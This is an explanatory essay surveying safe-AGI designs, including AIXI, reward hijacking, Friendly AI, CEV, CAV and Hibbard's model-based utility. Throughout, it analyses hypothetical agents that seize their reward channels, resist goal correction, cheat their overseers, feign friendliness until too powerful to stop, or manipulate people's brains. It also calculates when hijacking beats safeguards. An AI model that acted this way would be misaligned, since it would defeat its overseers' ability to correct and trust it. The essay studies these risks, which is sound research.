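# Safe AGI designs compared, from Friendly AI to boxed systems and oracles

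## The problem these designs address

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can solve problems in all domains at human level or above. Since Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, researchers have proposed many designs to keep such a system from harming people. Many of these researchers are AI builders, such as Ben Goertzel, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, or theorists of general intelligence, such as Marcus Hutter and Jürgen Schmidhuber. Yudkowsky and the Oxford philosophers around Nick Bostrom have not built general AI systems, but they belong in this group because they wrote the standard versions of several ideas that later designers adopt or dispute.

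These designs all respond to the worry that a highly capable machine may not have good goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. If that is right, a machine will not become kinder just because it becomes more intelligent, so its builders have to either give it the right goals or limit the damage the wrong ones can do.

### The agent in theory

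Most of this literature pictures an AGI as an agent, a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes. The textbook agent has a utility function *u*, a rule that gives each outcome a number. For every action *a* open to it, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results:

$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, u(o)$$

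It then takes the action with the largest total. A 50% chance of an outcome worth 10, with nothing otherwise, totals 5, so it beats a certain outcome worth 4. Anything *u* leaves out adds nothing to the total, however much people care about it.

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives an observation and a number called the reward, and learns to maximize its total reward. The reward might come from a game score, a sensor or a person pressing a button, so the programmers do not have to write down a number for every outcome.

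AIXI is Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives a simplified version in one line. Spread over two lines and with lighter notation, it comes to this:

$$W(h) = \sum_{p \text{ produces } h} 2^{-\text{length}(p)}$$

$$\text{next action} = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{x_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{x_{k+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{x_m} \Big[\sum_{t=k}^{m} r_t\Big]\, W(h)$$

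Each *p* is a computer program that represents one guess at how the world works, and *h* is one complete history of the agent's life, made up of what it has done and perceived so far and one way the rest might go. The first line counts only the programs that, given the actions in *h*, would produce the observations and rewards in *h*, which excludes any program that conflicts with what the agent has already seen. Each remaining program gets a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so a 10-bit program starts with a weight of about one in a thousand and a 20-bit program with about one in a million. AIXI therefore favours simple explanations until the data rule them out. In the second line, *a* is an action, *x* is the observation and reward that follow it, and the square bracket adds up the rewards from the present step *k* to the last step *m*. The alternating "max" and sum signs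 describe how AIXI plans. It considers each action, averages over the observations and rewards that might follow, assumes it will then choose the best next action, and repeats this to the end of its life.

AIXI considers every computable world that fits its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the first action of the plan with the highest expected total reward.

No other agent earns a higher expected reward than AIXI, averaged over all computable worlds with these weights. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that another agent can still do better in a particular world. Nobody can run AIXI itself because the formula is uncomputable, but researchers have run approximations. Hutter reports that one learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

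Two of AIXI's assumptions matter for safety. The first, called prior support or realizability, is that the true description of the world is among the hypotheses the system considers. The second is that the agent is cleanly separated from the world. AIXI considers only computable worlds, and AIXI itself is not computable, so it cannot represent itself as part of the environment. A real machine runs on hardware that people can unplug and that the machine might learn to alter. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2025 extension of the theory, by Meulemans and others, that places the agent inside its world, but most of the safety literature on AIXI predates it.

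### Seizing the reward

The formula contains only *r*, the number the agent receives as its reward. It has no term for the task, though the person who set up the reward intended *r* to stand for success at it.

Suppose an agent runs for 100 steps. If it does its task, it gets a reward of 0.8 per step, for a total of 80. It could instead spend 10 steps taking over the channel that delivers its reward, getting nothing during that time, and then give itself the maximum reward of 1 per step for the remaining 90 steps, for a total of 90. A reward maximiser that understands its situation will take over the channel. This is reward hijacking, which means getting high reward by seizing the process that issues it instead of doing the task.

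With these invented figures, honest work earns 0.8*n* over *n* steps and hijacking earns *n* − 10, so hijacking earns more only if the run is longer than 50 steps. If a failed attempt means no reward for the rest of the run, then in the 100-step case hijacking has the higher expected reward only when its chance of success is above eight in nine. Safeguards that would stop more than one attempt in nine are therefore enough to deter the agent. A designer can shorten the agent's horizon or strengthen the safeguards, and Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter do both by isolating a short-sighted learner in a sealed room. Neither change makes the agent care about the task, and safeguards that stop a weak system nearly every time may rarely stop a more capable one.

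Hutter thought a robot with AIXI for a brain would probably not hack its own reward, because that would lead to its death and so to little reward in the long run, though he referred readers to an analysis by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau. He also listed manipulating or threatening the teacher to get more reward among the robot's likely behaviours. His argument against reward hacking works only if the agent neglects its survival after taking control of its reward, and Ring and Orseau found that certain agents able to give themselves maximal reward end up caring only about their own survival.

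*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists several ways an agent might interfere with its reward. It might corrupt the observations on which the reward depends, rewrite the reward function, or take control of the memory location that stores the reward. If it learns its reward function from people while it operates, it might also tamper with the data they supply.

All of these problems differ from a more ordinary mistake, which Everitt and colleagues illustrate with a boat-racing program. The program went round in circles crashing into things instead of winning the race, because its designers had got the reward function subtly wrong. It never touched the scoring mechanism. Correcting the reward function would have fixed the program's behavior, but would not fix an agent that can write its own score.

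### Why different goals lead to similar behaviour

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2007 and 2008 that AI systems can be dangerous even if their goals are not badly chosen. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) sets out his reasoning, which borrows from microeconomics. An agent whose choices break certain axioms of rationality can be exploited by others, so a system that understands this and aims to act efficiently will modify itself to behave more like a textbook rational agent. Extra resources help such an agent with nearly any goal, and so does staying in existence, since it can't promote its goals once it has been switched off. Everitt and colleagues add self-improvement and the preservation of current goals to the list.

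Agents with very different goals will tend to seek power, resources and their own survival, a conclusion Bostrom called instrumental convergence. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe how such systems might copy themselves, break into other computers and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. An agent need not be hostile to do any of this. Instrumental convergence also makes reward hijacking worse, because an agent that has seized its reward channel has a reason to stop people from taking it back.

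The argument identifies a tendency, which other considerations can outweigh. Everitt and colleagues note exceptions where several agents deal with one another. An agent may do better by changing its own goals so that it always honours contracts, because others will then trade with it. The tendency's strength also depends on how much the goal demands. Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss Carl Shulman's proposal to give systems goals that a small share of humanity's resources would satisfy completely, so they would gain little by seizing the rest.

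The main doubt is about the premise that an AGI must be an agent that plans towards a goal. Eric Drexler argued against this in a private communication that Everitt and colleagues report. He suggested that AI tools could take over more and more of the work of AI research until the whole process was superhumanly intelligent, without any part of it being an agent. If he is right, Omohundro's reasoning may be sound but describe machines that nobody has to build. Bostrom and the writer Gwern Branwen reply that people will build them anyway, because agents are more useful. Omohundro's argument is therefore best taken as the conditional claim that we should expect a system to guard itself and gather resources if it pursues open-ended goals, plans far ahead and can act widely in the world.

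### Three families of design

Each of the designs tries to break that conditional somewhere, and they fall into three rough families.

- **Shape the goals.** The system acts freely in the world, and safety comes from what it is trying to achieve. Yudkowsky's Friendly AI, an AGI whose goals reliably benefit people, is the oldest of these.
- **Limit the channels.** The designers assume that the goals may be wrong and restrict the ways in which the system can affect the outside world. The usual name for this is boxing.
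- **Limit the role to answering.** The system's only output is answers to questions, and people decide what to do with them. Such a system is an oracle.

These categories overlap. Everitt and colleagues observe that designers can make an oracle out of almost any AGI if they restrict how it deals with the outside world, so an oracle is a boxed system that can only answer questions. But an oracle's designer usually also has to decide what goal the system should pursue when it answers.

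Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplies a second vocabulary, which sorts systems by the job they do. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world in pursuit of broad, possibly very long-range objectives. A tool is software that its makers did not design to pursue goals. If a town needed a bridge, an oracle would supply drawings, and a genie would build the bridge and stop. A sovereign charged with the town's welfare might decide for itself that a bridge was needed, where to build it, and what to do about people who objected. A tool would calculate loads, as engineering software does now.

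The four jobs don't correspond exactly to the three families. A sovereign's safety depends almost entirely on the quality of its goals, because nobody approves each step it takes. People can reconsider between commands to a genie, but if a command takes a year to carry out, the genie's goals matter as much as a sovereign's during that year.

### Two earlier verdicts

Sotala and Yampolskiy surveyed the whole field, including regulation and other proposals for society. For the medium term, they favored regulation, merging people with machines, confinement, oracles, and what they call motivational weaknesses (built-in traits that make a system easier to control, such as caring much more about the near future than the far). For the long term, they preferred value learning, in which the system works out what people want instead of having it written in by hand. They ranked architectures that copy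 the human mind next, considering them less reliable but possibly easier to build.

They thought confinement was worth having as a first line of defence, particularly if someone made it cheap enough for careless teams to use, but they feared it would create a false sense of security and did not expect it to hold a superhuman system. They saw oracles as a stepping stone. Owners would have strong incentives to turn an oracle into a system that acts on its own, and could do so fairly easily. They ruled out plain reinforcement learning as a route to safety because it works only as long as the system cannot change its environment against its controllers' will, which is the reward-channel problem again.

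Value learning came out ahead largely because the other designs in its family did worse. Sotala and Yampolskiy found that every simple moral rule proposed so far would go wrong if a superintelligent machine followed it. For example, a machine told to satisfy as many human preferences as possible might alter people's brains so that they wanted things that are easy to supply. They left open whether value learning is feasible, or even computable in reasonable time.

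Three years later, Everitt and colleagues catalogued proposals more than they ranked them, but they gave the most space to ways of repairing reinforcement learning, above all by having the system learn its reward function from people. After the successes of game-playing programs, they regarded reinforcement learning as the most promising framework for building AGI. They covered boxing and oracles together in one short entry, where they acknowledged that keeping a highly intelligent system in its box may be infeasible, though the technique may still be useful for more limited systems.

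The two surveys roughly agree on using restrictions for weaker systems and good goals for stronger ones. This agreement deserves moderate weight. Neither team had a superhuman system to test, so both relied on argument, and neither was neutral. Sotala worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, and Hutter created AIXI.

### How today's systems are built

Both surveys also came before the current way of building AI became dominant. To build the strongest current systems, developers first train a very large model on internet-scale text to predict the next piece of a sequence. They then fine-tune the model, partly with reinforcement learning, and add scaffolding, which is software that lets it plan, search and act over many steps.

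Genewein and colleagues, a mostly Google DeepMind team that includes Hutter, see similarities between modern AI systems and AIXI. Large-scale prediction can be seen as a rough, practical version of how AIXI weighs hypotheses, with planning added on top. But they acknowledge that a significant gap remains between AIXI theory and practice, and that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI. They also consider it an open question how far scaffolding amounts to real planning, or how far fine-tuned models learn to make decisions implicitly.

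Most of the designs that follow require a utility function that somebody can inspect, a world model (the part that predicts what will happen) kept separate from the goals, or explicit probabilities over hypotheses. The makers of a pretrained model can't simply read any of these off it. A proof about one of the designs therefore doesn't carry over to current systems without further argument. Some of the problems do carry over, because fine-tuning by reinforcement learning brings back a reward that a system might learn to game.

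Four questions help in comparing designs this different:

1. **What keeps it safe?** The answer might be the system's goals, a physical barrier, a short horizon or a human who has to approve each step.
2. **What does it assume?** AIXI needs the true world to be on its list of hypotheses, and many designs have some comparable condition that no real machine is certain to meet.
3. **What has anyone shown?** A theorem about an ideal agent, an experiment with a small program and a plausible argument are very different kinds of support.
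4. **What use is left?** Restrictions cost something, and the owners of a system that can do very little will be tempted to loosen them.

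## Yudkowsky's Friendly AI and extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2001) set out his design for Friendly AI in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. He had in mind a seed AI, a program that improves its own source code. He refused to rely on any safeguard that works only while the machine has limited intelligence or believes something false, because he expected it to outgrow both. He also assumed that its programmers would make mistakes about what it should want, so much of the paper explains how to build a system that helps people correct its goals.

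Suppose a system runs a city's traffic, and its programmers have told it to move every vehicle at 40 miles per hour. A programmer later tells it that this goal was a mistake. Whether the system accepts the correction depends on why it has the goal and whether it treats the goal as certain, not on how intelligent it is.

### Goals that borrow their value

In Yudkowsky's design, Friendliness is the only supergoal, his term for a goal the system pursues for its own sake. Everything else, including self-improvement, is a subgoal, which the system pursues only because it predicts that the subgoal will lead to Friendliness.

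If the speed rule is a subgoal, it is easy to correct. The system aimed for cars to travel at 40 because it predicted that this would help people. When the programmer reports that the rule is causing crashes, that prediction fails. The system has no other reason to keep the rule, so Friendliness doesn't have to overrule anything.

Yudkowsky therefore warned programmers never to promote a subgoal to a top goal. They might want a young AI to improve its own abilities before it helps the people around it, and be tempted to make self-improvement a separate top goal that outranks Friendliness. He told them to ask themselves why they want the AI to improve itself first, and to give it that reason, which is that a more capable Friendly AI could do more good later. The AI then puts self-improvement first only as long as that reason holds.

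### Why a fixed goal resists correction

The harder case is an error in the top goals themselves. Suppose the system has three supergoals, which are to prevent collisions, to make deliveries on time and to keep every vehicle at 40, and treats all three as correct by definition. If the programmer tries to delete the speed goal, the system refuses. It expects that its future self would stop pursuing that goal, so it would fulfil only two of its three current goals instead of all three.

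Explaining the mistake to the system won't help, because it has no goal concerning what the programmer wants. Everitt and colleagues list this tendency to preserve current goals among the convergent drives. Yudkowsky conceded that a threat to destroy the system might persuade it to change, but it would do even better by cheating if it thought it could get away with it.

Adding a higher goal of satisfying the programmers would make the traffic system give up the 40 mph rule, but it would also give the system a reason to make sure that they never felt like complaining again. In one of Yudkowsky's four mock dialogues about an AI that misunderstands an instruction, the AI has a goal of this kind. It readily drops its mistaken plan, then offers to rewire the programmer's brain for maximum satisfaction.

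### A goal treated as a hypothesis

Yudkowsky proposes external reference semantics, in which the system treats its supergoals as hypotheses about the real content of Friendliness. That content exists outside the system, and the system's current description of it may be wrong. What the programmer types is evidence about that content, much as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature. Tampering with the programmer would therefore make the evidence less reliable without changing what Friendliness is.

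Yudkowsky worked through an example with invented numbers, which fit the traffic case. The system starts out 90% confident that the speed rule is Friendly. It believes that the programmer would object to 90% of unFriendly rules but to only one Friendly rule in 10,000. Now picture 100,000 possible worlds. The rule is Friendly in 90,000 of them, and the programmer objects in 9 of those. It is unFriendly in the other 10,000, and she objects in 9,000 of those. Once the system has heard an objection, it must be in one of 9,009 worlds:

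$$P(\text{rule is mistaken} \mid \text{objection}) = \frac{9{,}000}{9{,}000 + 9} \approx 99.9\%$$

One typed sentence has raised the system's confidence that the rule is wrong from 10% to 99.9%. Nearly all of that increase comes from the system's belief that the programmer hardly ever condemns a good rule. If it expected her to object to 9% of good rules, the same sentence would raise its confidence to only about 53%.

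A system that reasons like this also has a motive to keep listening to its programmers. In Yudkowsky's example, the system has a 90% chance of acting on the right description of Friendliness if it asks them, and a 50% chance if it doesn't. Shutting them out would therefore make it less likely to achieve Friendliness, whatever Friendliness turns out to be.

Yudkowsky pointed out that attaching probabilities to goals is not enough to produce this behaviour. The "probabilities" might really be adjustable weights, and the system would then pursue whatever event adjusts them, which would bring back the brain-rewiring problem.

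The system's trust in its programmers is also circular, because it rests largely on their own word. Suppose the system reads about human nature and decides there is a 0.2% chance that they are thoroughly deluded. Their assurances then cannot raise its confidence in what they tell it above 99.8%. If it caught them in a deliberate lie about something basic, it might discard nearly everything they had taught it.

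A system can also stop being uncertain about its goals. If it thought it had learned everything its programmers could teach, it would gain nothing by listening to them, and it would defend any wrong conclusion it had reached as if it were a fixed goal. Yudkowsky himself later raised this objection against designs that rely on uncertainty about goals, an approach that Russell's assistance games formulate mathematically.

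A system can also accept a correction too late. In the third dialogue, the AI agrees to revise its goals, but it has already transformed the American Midwest. The AI in the fourth has learned to check first, because a ten-second delay does far less harm than destroying the Midwest by mistake.

### Learning the reasons behind a correction

The design so far gives the system information about what the programmers want. Shaper/anchor semantics adds information about why they want it. A shaper is anything that helps produce the content of the goals or modifies other shapers. It might be the moral belief that all people count equally, or the habit of expecting a reason before treating one person differently from another. An anchor marks a piece of content whose causes the system has incomplete information about.

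Suppose the programmer says that 40 mph was a mistake because children walk to school along Mill Road, but the school moved last year. A system that took her word would slow traffic on Mill Road. A system with shapers can keep the value behind her statement (children's safety matters more than a short delay) while correcting her false belief about where the school is. It would then slow traffic near the new school.

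Now suppose she says that 40 mph seems wrong on the river road at night, but she isn't sure why. It may be the noise. It turns out that nobody lives within earshot. The system treats her remark as an anchor, so it doesn't drop the matter when the noise explanation fails. It accepts that there may be another reason and looks for one. Yudkowsky warned programmers not to use anchors for emphasis, because an AI that received hundreds of them would correctly conclude that its programmers were nervous.

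Shapers let the system recover from moral errors its programmers haven't noticed. But the system needs to be good at philosophy to do this, and Yudkowsky was not confident that a young AI would be. He thought shapers might still be basically useless when a hard takeoff, a very rapid rise to superhuman intelligence, first became possible.

### Correcting the whole design

Suppose finally that the programmer says the speed rule was only a symptom, and that she and her colleagues built the AI's whole method of weighing goals wrongly. Causal validity semantics is meant to let the AI accept even this. The AI regards its entire goal system as the result of a chain of causes that began with its makers' intentions. A typing slip, a bug, a bit flipped by radiation or a bad design is an extraneous cause that has disturbed the chain, and the AI should undo the effect, just as someone who has typed "frqendly"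 corrects the spelling.

The rule behind this is that "Effects cannot have greater validity than their causes." Code can't have more authority than the intentions that produced it. But human intentions have causes too, and tracing them back leads to evolution and chemistry, which have no intentions. Yudkowsky acknowledged this flaw and proposed that the system should stop looking for an ultimate foundation and judge each part of its values against the whole, as a thoughtful person does. He called this conclusion "very tentative".

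Yudkowsky wanted the system to rest on what people have in common, so that the result wouldn't depend on who wrote the program. He argued that if you superimpose everyone's values, selfish desires cancel out because they point in billions of directions, while altruistic ones reinforce each other like the light in a laser. He offered no data for this guess about human psychology.

He also had no working program to test, so the case for the design rests on reasoning about imagined systems. Alignment Forum's *Creating Friendly AI*, a wiki summary of the paper, states that external reference semantics become necessary once the AI can resist changes to its supergoals. Yudkowsky expected that after a catastrophic failure, a mature AI would probably feign Friendliness until it was too powerful to stop.

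### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

Three years later, Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, revised his account of what a Friendly AI should aim for. Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, which he would choose if he knew the facts. Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV) applies this idea to humanity. The AI works out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together.

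The phrase "more the people we wished we were" covers cases like Fred's plan to murder Steve. Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, though he says it is because Steve hurts people and must be stopped. He also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to outgrow his own. A Fred who had outgrown it would be horrified by the plan, so the AI leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

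The AI extrapolates from everyone now alive, and the programmers count for no more than anyone else. Yudkowsky left it to the resulting collective volition to decide whether chimpanzees, for example, should count in a later round. Three quantities tell the AI how far to trust an extrapolation:

- **Spread** is how unpredictable the result is. It is large if Fred might grow into any of several quite different people.
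- **Muddle** is self-contradiction, as when Fred would complain if he got a banana and also if he didn't.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the result to the present Fred.

Wishes are coherent when many people's extrapolated volitions agree strongly, with little spread or muddle, and there is no strong disagreement. Strength and clarity matter as well as numbers, so a firm, clear preference held by 10% of people might block a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The AI also needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Yudkowsky imagined an 80% chance that our distant future selves would prize cheesecake for reasons we can't follow. That might justify protecting the world's cheesecakes, but not filling everyone's life with cheesecake.

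People now disagree about speed limits. If hurried drivers and worried parents would all settle on 20 mph near schools after seeing the crash figures and talking it over, their volitions cohere and the AI may act. If they would still disagree, it should leave the question for people to decide. A young AI that finds too much chaos in the extrapolation should call a programmer or shut itself down in an orderly way.

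Yudkowsky meant CEV to be only an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure for finding out what procedure humanity wanted next. Before he finished the paper, he came to think that strict rules about agreement could make a poor starting procedure too hard to replace, so he now wanted a strong enough win to be able to rewrite it completely.

This makes deep conflicts more dangerous. Yudkowsky considered the possibility that 80% of people would remain selfish even after extrapolation. They might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, or to let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. He called this "a real possibility" but still refused to write in a bill of rights, because he thought he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He instead suggested a Last Judge, a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no, though he was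 unsure whether the final theory would require one.

Unlike the programmer of the traffic system, who could correct it, the makers of a running CEV must not adjust it, since Yudkowsky regarded that as taking over the world. They may switch it off, but only until they set it irrevocably in motion. After that, an error in the extrapolation procedure gets fixed only if the procedure itself detects it. These limits keep a small group from imposing its morality on everyone else, but they make the design acceptable only if the verification beforehand is extraordinarily good.

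### Goertzel's alternative

Goertzel had praised the 2001 paper as "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years". In a March 2010 blog post, *Coherent aggregated volition*, Goertzel (2010) proposed a variant of CEV called Coherent Aggregated Volition (CAV), which he hoped would keep much of its spirit. CAV combines the goals and beliefs that people have now, whereas CEV uses extrapolated volitions. The system searches for a logically consistent set of goals and beliefs that it can express compactly and that includes people's actual volitions. Goertzel proposed finding this set with an optimization algorithm and suggested that researchers could build a prototype.

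Goertzel's main objection was to extrapolation itself. The LessWrong wiki entry *Coherent Aggregated Volition* summarises his argument that most people are inconsistent, and that an inconsistent person could develop in many different ways. Somebody then has to decide which future version of Fred counts, or how to combine them all, and Fred's present wishes don't settle that. Yudkowsky's "spread" measures how much these versions vary, but doesn't determine which one the AI should follow. Goertzel also objected that the result might be very far from anything people want today.

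CEV would be based on what the city's drivers would think about speed limits after years of learning and discussion. CAV would start from what they think now, remove the contradictions and look for a compact set of views that fits their current ones. People can check CAV's answer against their own opinions, which they can't easily do with CEV's.

But CAV has less protection against errors that nearly everyone shares. Yudkowsky proposed extrapolating partly because later generations may find some ordinary practice of ours as appalling as we find slavery. In a society where nearly everyone accepted slavery, removing contradictions from people's beliefs might have ended the practice or produced a more consistent defence of it.

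Goertzel did not claim that CAV would make an AGI provably Friendly, and he doubted that CEV would either. Some readers took "aggregated" to mean averaged, so in 2012 he restated CAV as Coherent Blended Volition. As LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition* explains, the system should form a "conceptual blend" of different values. If one town wants quiet streets and another wants fast deliveries, an average might be a medium speed that annoys both, while a blend might move the deliveries onto cargo bikes. Inventing such solutions is harder than averaging, so the new version loses some of the simplicity that was CAV's main attraction.

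### The "Scary Idea" dispute

Later in 2010, Goertzel attacked the reasoning behind the programme in his essay *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. (The Singularity Institute later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.) The Scary Idea is that anyone who builds an advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably cause the end of humanity. Goertzel had not found a careful written argument for this, so he reconstructed one from four premises.

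A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. Goertzel didn't think this mattered much, because engineers choose an architecture and teach the system rather than picking a mind at random. But designers can still fail to give a system the goal they intend. Yudkowsky's example in 2004 was an AI trained to make humans smile, which might end up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. He and Goertzel disagree about how accurately designers can produce the mind they want.

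**Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values may still go badly wrong.** Yudkowsky imagined human motivation as a sum of 245 drives. A programmer who copied ten of them perfectly would leave out 235, and the AI might then keep people safe by taking away their liberty. Goertzel doubted that approximate values must fail, and he expected an AGI that grew up among people to absorb much more than a list of drives. Human values have changed a great deal over the centuries without collapsing, which partly supports him. But those changes all took place among beings with human brains, so they are weak evidence about machines.

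**A hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it.** Goertzel accepted that a hard takeoff could happen, but he expected a slower period first, in which researchers could build AGIs at about the level of a toddler and study how they behaved. Events so far fit the order he expected, since developers have had years to study weaker systems. But Yudkowsky had argued in 2001 that a mature AI with bad goals would pretend to be Friendly. If he is right, good behaviour in toddler-level AGIs is little evidence of how mature ones will behave.

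**A hard takeoff will very probably be fatal unless the AGI is provably Friendly.** This conclusion depends on the other three, and Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove a real machine Friendly in an unpredictable world. He thought the theory of AGI ethics would have to grow out of experiments. The Institute's defenders could correctly answer that the difficulty of a proof doesn't make an unproven system safe, but this supports caution more than it supports the claim that a fatal outcome is very probable.

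I think Goertzel's essay does real damage to the claim of near-certainty and much less to the claim of serious risk.

 

In a published exchange in 2012 with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, Pei Wang, another AGI builder, objected that the Institute's approach rested on a view of intelligence that most of the AGI community does not share. The Institute pictured an AGI as something close to the textbook agent, while Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt with too little knowledge and too few resources. The goals of such a system change with its experience, so a guarantee about a fixed top goal would not apply to it. Wang's own design, like Goertzel's, relies on teaching.

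If Wang is right, a system of supergoals and subgoals may not fit the AGIs that people actually build. The worry behind it can still apply, because goals that change with experience can change for the worse. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that "Artificial Intelligence" was a misleading name for his subject and that "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. Anything that effectively steers the world towards outcomes people don't want is dangerous, whether or not it meets Wang's definition of intelligence.

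### What Yudkowsky concluded later

Yudkowsky soon criticized his own early work. In the 2004 paper he wrote that his younger self "didn't get the theory right on his first try, not even close", though he could see the foundations of extrapolated volition in that early work. He added that nothing he had written in the previous three years still matched his thinking by the time he published it, and that he might scrap CEV in 2005.

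He kept CEV as a long-term ideal but stopped treating it as a plan for the first AGI. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he argued that the values are far too complex for anyone to get right on a first attempt. The main alternative he discussed was a corrigible system, which lets people correct it or switch it off. He thought this was also very hard, because resisting correction helps an agent achieve almost any goal. The traffic system in the example from two decades earlier refused its programmer for the same reason.

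By 2025 he was arguing that nobody should build such a machine. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and called for an international halt. Developers of today's trained systems have no line of code where they could mark a supergoal as a hypothesis.

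## Hibbard's agents with values defined on a learned world model

In the year Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*, Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed a simpler way to give a machine good goals. He spent more than a decade repairing the proposal and arrived at a general answer to reward hijacking, which is to compute an agent's utility from its learned model of the world instead of from the signals it receives.

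### Rewarding machines for human happiness

Hibbard (2001), in *Super-intelligent Machines*, rejected rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Laws are ambiguous, and he worried that a super-intelligent machine would look for loopholes. He suggested that engineers first train simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then build the trained recogniser into a much more capable machine as its source of reward, so that it learned to do whatever made people happy.

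One danger Hibbard saw was that a machine that maximized average happiness might learn to let unhappy people die. He therefore wanted it to care for people more as a mother loves her children, valuing each child and putting effort where a child needs it. He also insisted that the machine should have no values in its own interest.

In a 2006 draft book chapter, Yudkowsky applied his smiley-face example to Hibbard's machine, asking whether it would fill the galaxy with molecular smileys. Hibbard answered in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) that this scenario is contradictory because it assumes the machine is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a human face.

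In an email of June 2006, Yudkowsky replied that the machine does not check its reward code and return it to the programmers if it seems wrong. He argued that early on, the machine can't make molecular smileys, so nobody ever labels one "not a smile". By the time it can make them, it can make so many that they outweigh any number of frowning programmers.

His essay *Magical Categories* explains why the training examples don't settle which images count as smiles. With only three black-or-white pixels, there are eight possible images and 256 ways to divide them into smiles and non-smiles. If a trainer labels five of the images, eight of those divisions still fit every label. Real images have far more pixels, so the labels leave far more divisions open, and which one the machine learns depends on how it generalises.

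Hibbard complained in a later email that Yudkowsky had shown no general problem, only examples that fail trivially. He was right that a superintelligence could distinguish a picture from a person, but that ability doesn't determine which of the two its reward code counts. As Yudkowsky pointed out, even a perfect smile detector would leave a worse problem, because the machine could wire real people's faces into permanent smiles.

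By then Hibbard had revised the design. In the 2004 version, which he quotes in a June 2006 email, the machine keeps relearning what happiness looks like, and the people it currently recognises reinforce that learning by agreeing with it. Yudkowsky thought this only changed what the machine would mass-produce, from smiles to things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!"

Hibbard eventually conceded a different error. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he wrote that the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He considered the smiley-face argument moot, but the two failures are closely related, because in both the machine gets its reward by changing the thing its designers used as a measure.

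### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) describe a general form of this problem. Their delusion box is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. At each step, the agent outputs an ordinary action and a small program. The world responds with an observation, which the program can alter before the agent receives it. Initially, the program leaves observations unchanged.

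They considered four ideal agents modelled on AIXI, which differ mainly in what they maximize.

| Agent | What it maximizes | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward contained in its observations | Yes, to set the reward permanently to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching, as soon as possible, a goal defined on its observations | Yes, to show itself the observations that count as success |
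| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to feed itself an easily predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Observations that rule out as many candidate worlds as possible | Not consistently, because the box hides the world it wants to learn about |

For the reinforcement learner, they worked out how confident the agent must be that a box exists. Let *P* be that confidence, and let *r̄* be the average reward for honest work, where 1 is the maximum. Trying the box is worth at least *P*, even if it yields nothing when there is no box. Honest work is worth at most *r̄* if there is a box and 1 if there isn't. The agent will therefore use the box once

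$$P > P\,\bar r + (1-P), \quad\text{which means}\quad P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest work earns 0.7, the agent tries the box by the time it is 77% sure the box exists. Exploring the world can make it that sure.

The reinforcement learner can fake its reward without altering its other observations, so it can still see threats coming and protect itself. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to blind themselves to fake success.

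They argued for most of these results without fully proving them, and the knowledge-seeker result covers an ideal version that already knows its environment. Few owners would want a pure knowledge-seeker, and Hibbard wanted a remedy that would work for agents with ordinary jobs.

### Utility computed on a model of the world

Hibbard arrived at this approach by thinking about his dogs. He couldn't see them, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and was content about it. His contentment depended on his mental model of the dogs rather than on what he could see or hear, so he had a reason to avoid delusions that would distort the model.

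*Model-based Utility Functions*, which Hibbard circulated in 2011 and published in 2012, turns this into a two-step calculation. The agent first looks for the program *q* that best explains its history *h*, which records its actions as well as its observations. It weighs how probable *q* makes the history against a prior ρ that favours short programs:

$$q_0 = \arg\max_q\; P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

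It then computes utility on the hidden states *z* of that model, averaging over the states that it thinks possible:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q_0)\; u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

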